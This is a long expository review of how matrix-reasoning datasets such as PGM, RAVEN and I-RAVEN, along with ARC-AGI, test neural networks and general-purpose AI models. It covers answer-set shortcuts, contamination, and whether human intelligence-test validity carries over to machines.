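A context-blind model, which is a network trained and tested on the answer panels alone, can reveal shortcuts in a matrix dataset. It cannot work out the rules without the grid, so it should score at the chance level of 12.5%. If it scores higher, something in the answer panels must indicate which one is correct.

Barrett and colleagues trained a context-blind model on PGM because they knew strong networks can exploit statistical patterns in multiple-choice answers. It scored 22.4% in the neutral regime, about what a solver would score by knowing one answer in nine and guessing the rest. On items with a single triple, the model scored 30.1% when the rule was OR but 15.7% when the rule was progression.

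This makes some of the other results on PGM less impressive. The simple convolutional network's 33.0% is about 20 points above chance but only 11 points above the context-blind score. That network received all the panels together, so it could have used the same clue. WReN scores each answer separately and cannot compare them, so its 62.6% is less doubtful. In PGM's other regimes, the context-blind model scored between 11.6% and 18.4%, so the clue helped little there.

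### The flaw in RAVEN

The problem was much worse in RAVEN. A network called CoPINet scored 91.4% on it, against 84.4% for college students, and its developers reported superhuman performance. Other researchers later found that context-blind models, which see only the answer choices and not the puzzle, could score as high as 94.2%. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, a solver could find the right answer by choosing the panel whose attributes were most common among the choices.

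An invented example shows why. Suppose the right answer is four grey squares, and each wrong answer changes one attribute, as in RAVEN.

| Attribute changed | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Number | Two grey squares; three grey squares; five grey squares |
| Type | Four grey circles; four grey triangles |
| Shade | Four white squares; four black squares |

Five of the eight answers have four shapes, because four of the seven wrong answers change the type or shade instead of the number. Six answers have squares, and six have grey shapes. A solver who picks the most common number, type and shade therefore arrives at four grey squares without seeing the grid. This method would fail if every wrong answer changed the same attribute. For example, if the wrong answers had seven different wrong numbers of shapes, no number would be the most common.

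A network can learn to take this vote without being explicitly taught, because training favours whatever reduces the error. The vote also works on the test items, because the same program generated both the training and test items.

The flaw is easy to miss because the invented set meets Wang and Su's condition that missing any rule must leave at least two possible answers. For example, someone who works out the number and type but not the shade still has to choose between grey, white and black. But the condition assumes that the solver starts from the grid, so it does not prevent anyone from comparing the answers.

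Psychologists had known about this kind of flaw for decades. White and Zammarelli (1981), in *Convergence principles*, proposed three principles for deducing the right answer from the answer set alone and showed how they applied to two intelligence tests. Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023), in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, cite an earlier study in which counting the recurring elements was enough to identify the right answer to about half the items in Raven's Advanced test and 75% of those in another matrix test.

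People seem to benefit less than networks do from working backwards from the answers. The eye-tracking study *The Development of Relational Reasoning* again linked response elimination to poor performance, among children as well as adults. People also lack the long training in which a network can learn a shortcut like the majority vote.

### Rebuilding the answers

I-RAVEN keeps RAVEN's grids but uses a branching procedure to create the answer choices. Starting from a panel of four grey squares, the program might add a copy with five shapes instead of four. It then copies both panels with circles instead of squares, and copies all four panels in black instead of grey. Each number, type and shade appears in exactly four of the eight resulting choices, so a solver can no longer find the correct answer by picking the most common features.

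The table shows how this affected the scores that Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected.

| Solver | Panels shown | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Answers only | 71.9% | 12.2% |
| SCL | Answers only | 94.2% | 12.2% |
| CoPINet | Answers only | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| WReN | All | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| CoPINet | All | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| SCL | All | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| College students | All | 84.4% | No score given |

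The context-blind scores fell to around chance. CoPINet's 14.2% is slightly higher than chance would usually produce on a test set of 14,000 items, so a weak clue may remain, but it helps little.

With the grid visible, CoPINet lost 45.3 points, while SCL's score went up. CoPINet's design may have made it especially good at the majority vote, because one of its components compares each answer with a summary of the others. Like WReN, the full version of SCL completes the grid with one answer at a time, so it had no direct way to use the majority vote, even on RAVEN. CoPINet and SCL had therefore learned very different things, despite their almost identical scores on RAVEN. Testing a context-blind model can show that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular network relies on it.

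The new answers also make partial knowledge more useful, which may be why WReN improved. In the invented RAVEN-style set, someone who knows only the right number still has five answers to choose from, and someone who knows only the right type has six. In the balanced set, knowing either one leaves four.

RAVEN-FAIR is another attempt to repair the same dataset. A context-blind ResNet scored 17.2% on it, far less than on the original RAVEN but more than the 12.5% it scored on I-RAVEN. Some of the bias remains, so Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend using I-RAVEN.

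Pallentin and colleagues used the same kind of balance in the HeiQ, a test for people. In its items with three rules, the eight answers cover every combination of following and breaking each rule. Among 76 people who also took Raven's Advanced test, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.81, so removing the shortcut did not greatly change who did well. The HeiQ predicted final school grades somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.38 for Raven's (ignoring the sign, since lower grades are better in Germany), but the comparison included only 72 people and the difference was barely statistically significant.

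### What a passed check proves

A context-blind model's chance-level score does not prove that the answers contain no clue, because a different model might still exploit one. When Barrett and colleagues also trained their context-blind model to identify the rules, its score in PGM's neutral regime fell from 22.4% to 13.5%, even though the answer panels, and therefore the clue, were unchanged. The check on I-RAVEN is more convincing because the same kinds of network had exploited the flaw in RAVEN so successfully.

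The check also cannot detect a shortcut that uses the grid. In the earlier worked item, whose answer was four squares, three of the context panels contain circles, three contain triangles and two contain squares. A solver could find the missing shape by choosing the one that appears least often, without noticing that each row has one of each. This works whenever each value appears three times in the completed grid. A context-blind model would score at chance on such items even if every network that saw the grid was only counting. Shuffling the context panels would be a better test, because it would disrupt a solver that compares rows but not one that counts.

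*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in tests of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The models scored close to chance without an image, so they would pass a check like the one for matrices. But most still scored well above chance when much of the image was blacked out or obscured by noise. In another experiment, the researchers replaced an object in a photograph with something unrelated, then asked whether the original object was there. The correct answer was always no, but six models answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time, so they often did not rely on the relevant part of the image.

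Adapting a principle from animal psychology, Geirhos and colleagues suggest that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut can explain its performance. By this standard, CoPINet's score on RAVEN is not good evidence of reasoning. SCL's score on I-RAVEN is better evidence, since the majority vote cannot explain it, but other shortcuts might.

### Asking the solver to produce the answer

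A more direct way to prevent shortcuts in the answer panels is to remove those panels and have the solver produce the missing figure. Pekar, Benny and Wolf (2020) trained a network to do this in *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests*, and they point out that producing an answer is by definition harder than choosing one from a set.

*A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions* (Weber, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) used a computer test in which people build the answer by switching 24 symbols on or off. There are about 16.8 million possible combinations, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. The format also allows credit for each rule. In a study of 198 students, the average student solved 38% of the items but applied 63% of the rules correctly. In a second study, with 169 participants, the score for individual rules predicted school grades better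 than the number of items solved, especially among people of lower ability.

A machine's answers are harder to mark if it draws the missing panel instead of choosing from given options, because more than one panel may be acceptable. *Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) describes a program that finds the patterns common to the first two rows and uses them to calculate the missing panel's attributes, but the patterns sometimes allow several values for an attribute or do not determine it at all. A marker then has to check whether the drawing follows the rules, rather than whether it matches one correct picture.

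A solver can also produce a suitable figure without finding a rule. *Modeling Gestalt Visual Reasoning on the Raven's Progressive Matrices Intelligence Test* (2019) used an inpainting model, a network that fills in missing parts of pictures. The model was trained on photographs of objects, yet it scored 27 out of 36 on Raven's Coloured test, where guessing would give about six. Many of the easier Coloured items can be solved by continuing a visible pattern, so this result does not show that the method would work on a 3×3 grid with an addition rule. The choice of items therefore matters as much as the answer format.

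Researchers can also ask the solver to state the rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to make the same change to a new one. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. The AI models received each colour as an arbitrary number, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rule that involved finding the least frequent numbers, sorting them and taking the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and produced the right answer, but it would probably have failed if the colours had been numbered differently. A model may not have used the rule it states, though in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the answer was consistent with the stated rule.

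A rule that fits by accident is also less likely to give the right answer on several tests. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, each with ten grids on which to apply the same rule. The best model they tested got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A single wrong cell makes a grid incorrect, so a model may have failed some puzzles despite finding the right rule. Even so, getting one grid right often doesn't show that a model can apply the rule reliably. The same safeguard would be easy to add to computer-generated matrices, because a program that makes one item can make many more with the same rules.

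## Novelty and the testing of general-purpose models

The networks in the previous sections had far more practice on matrices than a person taking Raven's test. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, seem closer to that person's position. Developers train them on large, varied collections of text and images, and a researcher can then give them a matrix item with only written instructions. A model that solves the item may have worked out something new, or its training data may have contained very similar puzzles.

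### What makes an item new

Whether an item is new depends on the solver's experience. An item that tests fluid intelligence in one person may test only recall in another who has seen it before. An item can also be new in some respects and familiar in others. The table shows what different solvers have typically encountered before the test.

| Solver | This exact item | The rules | The format |
|---|---|---|---|
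| Person taking Raven's test for the first time | No | Partly, from everyday life | No |
| Network trained and tested on PGM's neutral regime | No | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose model | Usually unknown | Probably, from written descriptions | Probably |

The last row is partly guesswork, because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data. But Carpenter and colleagues published their list of rules in 1990, and RAVEN appeared in 2019 with a paper that explains how its items work. A model trained on a large part of the public internet has probably processed some of this material. A psychologist would consider a person coached if they had studied the same papers. Still, reading that a matrix row can follow a progression is much less preparation than practising on 1.2 million items, and many people who take Raven's test have also seen a few such puzzles. A general-purpose model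 is probably better prepared than a newcomer but less prepared than a specially trained network.

Contamination means that a model's training data include test items or very similar ones. Exact copies are the worst case, since the model might recall the answer, but researchers can avoid them by generating fresh items. Fresh items don't rule out practice on similar ones, which can make a large difference. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* trained small vision-language models on visual puzzles and then tested them on 400 others. The best mixture of training puzzles raised accuracy from 24.7% to 48.8%.

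The researchers took this as evidence that the models had learned logical deduction. But the training puzzles came from two of the four collections used in the test, so the models may have learned habits that suit those collections. The researchers also found that models could reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, and that they often reasoned less consistently after the extra training. Coaching similarly raises people's scores without making them better at much else.

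### Ten models on images and strings

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested ten general-purpose models on NeuroCognition, a benchmark that adapts three psychological tests. One of the adapted tests is a matrix test with image and text versions.

The image version has 140 items from RAVEN, 20 from each of the dataset's seven layouts. The model received the grid and the eight answers as a single picture. For the text version, a program generated 200 new items in which each cell holds a string of characters. One rule applies along the rows and another down the columns. In an invented example, the strings in each row might have two, four and six characters, and every string might begin with a digit. A string missing from the end of a row would need six characters, starting with a digit.

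The models answered the text items in one format by choosing from eight strings and in the other by writing the missing string. A program accepted any string that obeyed all the rules, so "7kQm2d" would be one of many correct answers to the invented item.

The models had no practice item but otherwise got more help than the examiner gives in Raven's test. Their instructions included the test's name and directions to analyse the rows and columns and infer the rules. A model trained on text about Raven's matrices could therefore connect the task with that text.

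The table shows the results for three of the models. The image scores are averages over the seven layouts.

| Solver | Images | Text, choosing | Text, writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.9% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.1% | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10.0% | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| People | 81.4% | 43.0% | 44.4% |

The human score for images comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of college students, although they published a slightly higher figure, 84.4%. Haznitrama and colleagues tested nine people on the text items.

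The highest image scores were 49.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 40.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 35.7% for GLM 4.6V, and the average for all ten models was about 25%. Someone guessing on 140 items would usually score between 7% and 18%, so the two Grok models, with 10.0% each, and GLM 4.5V, with 12.9%, did no better than chance.

RAVEN's answer sets can reveal the right answer, so a high score on these items would have been hard to interpret. But most of the models scored so low that neither this flaw nor any exposure to RAVEN in training can have helped them much.

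Qwen3-VL's lead is harder to explain. It scored 21 points more than GPT-5 on the matrices, but a general advantage in reading images is unlikely to be the reason. On the easier level of an image-based spatial memory test in the same benchmark, GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1 and Qwen3-VL scored 0.03. Qwen3-VL may have been trained on similar matrices or used the clue in the answers, but there is no direct evidence of either.

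The pattern of difficulty also differed between the models and the students. The students in Zhang and colleagues' study did best on the layout with one shape in the centre of each panel and worst on the 3×3 grids of shapes. The ten models averaged 28.5% and 30.0% on these two layouts, so they did poorly even on the simplest pictures, and extra shapes did not noticeably lower their scores.

### Why the text scores were higher

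The models did significantly better on text than on images, while people did much worse on text. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with images comes from the models rather than the task. They also argue that both versions test fluid intelligence, because by definition it does not depend on whether a problem is presented in pictures or words.

However, the comparison has a weakness because the image and text items use different rules. The image items involve the size, shade, type, number and position of shapes. The text items may require an even number of vowels, characters in sorted order, or a certain type of character in every second place. Checking the text rules by eye is laborious, which may partly explain the low scores of the nine people, who rated their mental effort at 6.5 out of 7. Researchers would have to present the same items both as pictures and as descriptions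 to find out how much of the models' trouble with images comes from perceiving them.

The human average for text is also imprecise. Each person answered 15 items in each format, and their scores varied so much that the average could easily be 13 points too high or too low. Grok 4 Fast's 69.0% is clearly above the human average for choosing an answer, but GPT-5's 54.0% might not be.

### Choosing an answer or writing one

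GPT-5 did better when it wrote the answer than when it chose one from a list, and the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast. People's average score hardly changed between the two formats, although some individuals did better in one or the other.

Losing the chance to guess explains only part of Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 56.0% to 38.5%. If it could solve 38.5% of the items and guessed among eight options on the rest, it would get 38.5 + 61.5/8 = 46.2% right. The other ten points must come from something else. A model that knows only one of the two rules can often eliminate some options. The answer sets may also contain a clue, because the program made the wrong strings by altering the right one, much as RAVEN's generator did with shapes. Haznitrama and colleagues report no context-blind test that would settle this.

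The models' settings also differed. Most models wrote out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. The researchers switched this off for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, because on the matrices their reasoning had grown so long that they ran out of space and scored lower. Both did better at choosing, whereas GPT-5, which did reason, did better at writing. The difference may therefore come from the setting as much as from the models.

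In a separate experiment, Haznitrama and colleagues compared four models with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning off improved scores when the models chose a string from the options, but had mixed effects when they wrote the string themselves and on the image items. The researchers think that long reasoning about eight similar options makes the models less accurate. A clue in the answer sets could produce the same pattern if the correct string is the one most like the others and models tend to pick it when they answer without reasoning. That would also explain why the gain was limited to one text format, but it is speculation until someone tests the models on the answer options alone.

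The researchers also gave all ten models a list of possible rules as a hint. For the image items, the list included changes in steady steps, adding or removing figures, and three values that each appear once per row. On average, the hints made no significant difference in any version of the test. Haznitrama and colleagues infer that the models' weakness is in the abstract reasoning itself rather than in knowing which patterns to consider.

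This is plausible for the text items. On the image items, a model that misreads the panels can't use a list of rules, however well it reasons. The models may also have learned the rules already, in which case the hints added nothing new. People in Krautter and colleagues' experiment improved after learning the difficult rules, but they could see the figures clearly.

### How the models went wrong

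From the models' written reasoning, Haznitrama and colleagues identified three kinds of error:

- **Misreading the item:** the model described features that were not there.
- **Overcomplicating the rule:** the model passed over a simple relation between neighbouring cells and proposed something grander, such as a symmetry across the whole grid.
- **Failing to carry out the rule:** the model identified suitable rules but wrote a string that did not follow the item's actual logic.

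In one text item, Gemini 3 Pro counted 6, 10 and 13 characters in the strings in the first row and 6, 9 and 12 in those in the second, and suggested that the lengths might form an arithmetic progression. Only the second row rises in equal steps, and the real rule concerned the types of characters. In another item, the answer needed five lowercase vowels and four capital letters, but GPT-5 wrote "aeiOuEsTH", which has four capitals and only four lowercase vowels. The researchers give this as an example of the third kind of error, but GPT-5 had inferred that the string needed six vowels, capital or lowercase, and its answer has six, so it seems to have correctly followed a slightly wrong rule.

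Only the first kind of error is a failure of perception. The researchers do not report how often each kind occurred on the matrices, so their examples cannot show how much of the low image score comes from misreading the pictures.

### Video models that draw the answer

A video model generates a short video from a picture and a written instruction. In *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, Deng (2025) gave six of these models a picture of an unfinished 3×3 matrix and an instruction to complete it. The task had no answer panels that a model could guess from or exploit. Each model generated an eight-second video, and markers compared its last frame with the correct solution.

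Each of the six models attempted 15 matrices. OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 11 (73%), Luma Ray 2 solved none, and the average was 42.2%. People and an AI model, GPT-4o, marked the videos on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counted as a success. Across all the tasks in the study, the human and GPT-4o marks had a correlation of 0.949.

Deng takes the overall results as strong evidence that video models have begun to reason. Sora 2 did well when shapes or numbers changed in a regular progression, but it had trouble with rotations and with several rules at once. The students Carpenter and colleagues tested also made more errors as the number of rules rose. But a model that only continued a visible pattern would show the same weakness. The inpainting network that did well on Raven's Coloured test probably worked this way. Because the test had only 15 items, Sora 2's true success rate on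 puzzles of this type could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The scores also can't be compared with those on RAVEN, because Deng generated the matrices with a different program.

### ARC-AGI and the search for unfamiliar puzzles

Matrix datasets reuse a short list of rules, so their items are not very new to anyone who knows the list. ARC-AGI, a series of tests that grew out of the 2019 critique of AI benchmarks *On the Measure of Intelligence*, is designed to avoid this. The puzzles in its first two versions show coloured grids before and after a change, as in ConceptARC. Their rules vary much more than those in a matrix dataset, and the organisers keep some of the puzzles hidden for testing. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, describes the first two versions on its *Leaderboard* as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", which is close to what psychologists claim for Raven's matrices.

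People get many of these puzzles wrong. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 people recruited online averaged 76% on the first version's training puzzles and 64% on its public test puzzles. The organisers of the second version, ARC-AGI-2, required at least two people to have solved each puzzle within two attempts, which shows that people can solve every puzzle but not that a typical person could.

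AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen quickly. Haznitrama and colleagues list 9.9% for GPT-5 and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models they tested. By July 2026, a model costing about four cents per puzzle had reached 61.4%, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The winner of the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24%, according to the organisers' *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard. The two competition scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to progress.

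Haznitrama and colleagues tested only models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. ARC-AGI-2 scores have risen considerably since then, so the study's matrix scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Frieder's system solves a puzzle by writing programs. Several copies of a language model each independently write and test a program meant to turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. Another component then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. A person working on a matrix does something similar when they test a possible rule on the second row before applying it to the third.

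Hidden puzzles prevent a model from memorising the answers, but not from becoming familiar with the format. Language models usually receive the colours in ARC grids as numbers. *ARC Prize 2025 Refinement Loops Drive AI Reasoning Progress*, a 2025 summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that models used the right colours without being told which colour each number stood for. The colours cannot be worked out from the numbers alone, so the models had probably been trained on ARC material. Knowing the colours would not solve a puzzle, but that training might help.

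The third version, ARC-AGI-3, introduced in March 2026, makes the task less familiar by replacing the grids with small video games. The solver gets no instructions and has to play to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as a baseline set by people who were new to the game.

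The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the organisation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that kept the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. These results are better evidence that a model can cope with novelty than a high score on RAVEN would be, because each game has its own rules and the model has to find them while playing. The standard software lowered Astra's score by more than a third because it kept only the notes that Astra selected, so a low score on an unfamiliar task can reflect the testing software as well as the model's ability to handle something new.

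## Whether the inference from score to ability carries over to machines

When a person does well on Raven's test, a psychologist infers that they would also do well at other kinds of reasoning. To draw the same conclusion about a machine, someone has to accept five premises:

1. In people, a matrix score indicates fluid intelligence.
2. The items make the same demands on the machine as on a person.
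3. The machine finds the rules instead of using a shortcut.
4. The machine has had no special preparation for such items.
5. The machine's score is related to its other abilities in the way a person's is.

### From people to machines

The inference from score to ability has good support in people, although researchers still disagree about why scores on different tests correlate. That evidence does not automatically apply to machines, because a correlation found in one group can be absent in another. For example, shoe size predicts reading skill among schoolchildren, since older children have bigger feet and read better, but it predicts almost nothing about reading skill among adults.

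Yang and Kunda similarly point out that psychologists use the word "intelligence" for whatever makes people's performances on many tasks correlate, and that a machine might perform just as well for a different reason. They therefore want evidence that the underlying mechanisms are the same, or at least equivalent, before anyone describes a machine in terms of human abilities.

The best argument for extending the inference to machines is that psychologists have a theory of what the matrix items require. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a solver has to find abstract relations and keep track of several goals at once. If a machine has to do the same, its success should be evidence of a similar ability.

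However, a language model that writes out its reasoning has a record of every intermediate result, while a person taking Raven's test has to remember them. In another test from the benchmark by Haznitrama and colleagues, eleven people searched a set of boxes for hidden tokens, trying not to reopen boxes they knew to be empty. They averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see all their earlier moves, which suggests how much a record can help. They blamed their mistakes on forgetting. The models could always see the earlier moves, yet several scored close to zero when the boxes appeared only in an image. The test was therefore hard for people and models for different reasons.

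A person who takes notes is still reasoning. But if much of the difference between people's matrix scores comes from how well they keep track of goals, a solver with a written record avoids much of what makes the test hard. Its score would then overstate its ability relative to people who took the test without notes.

The tests given to people and machines also differ. Yang and Kunda note that human tests are short, to avoid exhausting the test-taker, and that they show varied figures and spread the difficulty evenly. Machine datasets repeat a few shapes and rules thousands of times. The psychologist Susan Embretson's Cognitive Design System would meet the requirements for human tests, but Yang and Kunda found that nobody had used it to build a test for AI.

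### Shortcuts and preparation

The objection about shortcuts is the easiest to answer, because researchers can usually remove a shortcut once they know about it, as they did by rebuilding RAVEN's answer sets. There may always be another undiscovered shortcut, but the objection is stronger when a critic names a possible shortcut that researchers can test for.

Special preparation is a more serious problem, particularly for a network trained on matrix problems. Coaching raises a person's score only modestly, but such a network would score at chance without its training, so its final score mostly reflects what it learned from very long practice. A general-purpose model's broad training, by contrast, may be a fair equivalent of the preparation people get from everyday life.

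Yang and Kunda consider two ways to avoid the problem. A researcher could stop talking about intelligence and claim only that the system solves more items than people do, but that comparison is unfair because only the system has practised. Claiming that the system is useful does not work either, because psychologists deliberately made such tests unlike everyday tasks, so a program that only solves matrices has almost no practical use.

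### Comparing an item with a whole learning task

Much of the research on machines and matrices relies on the analogy that an intelligence test is to a person as an AI test is to an AI system. Yang and Kunda write that the analogy, as people usually understand it, "simply does not hold". They think it can be repaired, because researchers have matched the wrong things.

Yang and Kunda appeal to structure mapping, Gentner's theory that a good analogy matches relations rather than appearances. Researchers treat a matrix item given to a person and one given to a network as equivalent because they look alike. To find out what role an item plays in human testing, Yang and Kunda go back to the origin of intelligence tests. The French education ministry wanted to know which children were suited to modern schooling. Alfred Binet collected problems that children of a given age could usually solve,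 and used them to work out each child's mental age. The ratio of mental age to actual age served as an index, so a ten-year-old who could solve only what a typical eight-year-old could solve would get 8/10, or 0.8. The purpose was to compare each child's ability to learn at school with that of their peers.

An AI system shows its ability to learn by training on one set of examples and then handling another. Yang and Kunda conclude that a single test item for a person corresponds to a whole learning task for a machine, with its own training set and test set.

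| | Human test | Usual comparison | Yang and Kunda's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What takes the test | A person | A trained network | A system that can learn |
| One item | One matrix | One matrix | One learning task, such as a PGM regime |
| What makes an item harder | More rules, or less obvious ones | More rules, or less obvious ones | Test material less like the training material |
| What the score measures | Ability to learn, relative to other people | Supposedly, reasoning | Ability to learn, relative to other systems |

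On this view, WReN's 62.6% in PGM's neutral regime is more like a person's answer to one of the easier items on Raven's test than a person's score of 62.6% on the whole test. PGM's eight regimes together make up a very short test.

If the regimes form a fixed scale of difficulty, they should rank in roughly the same order for different networks, and they largely do. Among the five hardest regimes, WReN, MXGNet and SCL, when trained without explanations, all scored highest on held-out attribute pairs, followed by held-out triples, extrapolation, line type and shape colour. But the differences between the lowest scores are small, and the later Slot Abstractor scored almost twice as high on extrapolation as on held-out triples. The order of difficulty therefore depends partly on the network's design.

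Yang and Kunda accept that nobody can yet write one test for all AI systems, because most systems can attempt only certain tasks. They suggest building a test for each type of problem, and combining several types once more general systems exist.

General-purpose models can attempt many kinds of task, but outside researchers usually can't retrain them from scratch for each one. A partial solution is to make the model learn during the test, as the games in ARC-AGI-3 do. A single matrix also contains something to learn, but much less.

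Even with this repair, researchers would still have to show that a system that learns well from matrices also learns well from other material. Otherwise they would have measured only how well it learns matrices.

### Three accounts of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Freiesleben compares three accounts of what this requires and asks which best suits language models.

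On the causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For a matrix score to meet this standard, the model would have to contain something, such as a mechanism for finding relations, that raises the score when it works better.

The causal account is demanding even for people, since g may be a summary of many abilities and not a cause. Freiesleben thinks it is even harder to defend for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than just behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study models' internals might one day find a mechanism for reasoning, but so far they have mostly identified narrower ones, such as those involved in addition or in representing the Golden Gate Bridge. A strict defender of the causal account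 could conclude that nobody can measure reasoning in a language model. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because words for abilities help people describe and predict what models do.

In the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular conclusion from the score. Concluding that a model will solve most new I-RAVEN items requires only a good sample of items and a fair test, but concluding that it can reason about unfamiliar problems requires much more evidence. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the model at work would also have to consider the consequences of a mistake.

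A researcher can use this account without deciding whether reasoning exists as a thing inside the model. Freiesleben objects that the account does little to define reasoning, and that without a definition it is hard to know which evidence matters. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical abilities usually need support from the third account.

The nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, defines an ability by its place in a network of relations to other abilities and to things people can observe. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, for example, reasoning covers several kinds of task and is related to working memory. Scores on a valid reasoning test should therefore rise with scores on other reasoning tests and, to some extent, with scores on memory tests. They should be unrelated to scores for abilities the theory treats as separate, such as social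 intelligence.

This account implies that a matrix score alone cannot show that a model reasons. Researchers would have to give many models matrices and other tests, including ones of deduction and planning, and check whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because it explains what "reasoning" means without assuming that a reasoning mechanism exists. Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if an ability causes the scores, correlations should be among its effects, so a test whose scores lack them fails on the causal account too. If there is no such cause, a good fit with the nomological network still partly justifies using the word "reasoning".

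Borsboom also doubts that psychologists can describe a network in enough detail to determine what a term means. Freiesleben answers that this is easier with language models, because one model can take any number of tests. But researchers also need many different models, and these are harder to find because models from the same developer often have much in common.

The hardest case is a conflict between the theory and the data. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models are very good at reasoning but very poor at tasks that test working memory. The tests might be bad, or a theory of human abilities might not fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to validate their tests properly. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence of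 construct validity.

### A general factor across models

The nomological account is also the closest to how psychologists justify the human test, so the correlations across models can be compared with those across people. At first sight they look alike. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks in areas such as science questions, programming and competition mathematics. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark loaded on it at 0.76 or higher.

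Zhu found much the same with twelve benchmarks. Across 96 model configurations with scores on all of them, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Both studies used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so Zhu's result is not independent confirmation. Some of Zhu's configurations are also the same model at different settings, so the sample contains fewer than 96 distinct models.

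In people, the main candidate for such a factor is g, but in models there are simpler candidates. A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's factor. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main factor across models often measures little more than their size, meaning the number of adjustable weights. Psychologists developed their statistical methods for people, who do not differ in anything as dominant as model size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size from Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

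Larger and newer models may really be more capable, and Zhu agrees that the part of the factor connected with release date includes real progress. But as in the example of children's feet, any two skills that improve with age will be correlated in a group of mixed ages, even if they have nothing else in common. The correlations that remain after researchers allow for size or date are therefore better evidence of a shared ability, and 0.48 is still substantial.

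It is also unclear whether there is only one factor. Zhu describes an earlier study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60, and notes that the number depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu's own tests gave mixed results. Four benchmarks based on paid work and tool use did not form a factor of their own. But with the best-fitting prediction methods, several factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one factor did. With another type of method, one factor predicted the score better.

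### Where matrices fit in

These analyses did not include matrices. Haznitrama and colleagues separately compared the matrix scores of the ten models they had tested with the models' scores on other benchmarks. Scores on the image matrices correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, but at only 0.09 with the models' average score on eleven general benchmarks. The researchers take this to mean that the image matrices isolate an ability for abstract visual reasoning that ordinary benchmarks often miss.

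If models' scores on matrix problems are unrelated to their general performance, the problems work very differently in models and in people. A matrix test might still measure something interesting about a model, but it could not stand in for general performance the way Raven's test stands in for general intelligence in people.

But the samples are far too small to settle this. Only six of the ten models had an ARC-AGI-2 score, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, was well ahead of the others on both tests. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.65, which could easily arise by chance with only five models. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.87 in six models, and about −0.57 to 0.68 for the correlation of 0.09 in ten. These intervals overlap, so the true correlations might not differ.

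The two correlations also come from different sets of models. Qwen3-VL had the highest score on the image matrices and GLM 4.6V the third highest, but neither had an ARC-AGI-2 score. A fair comparison would use the same models for both correlations.

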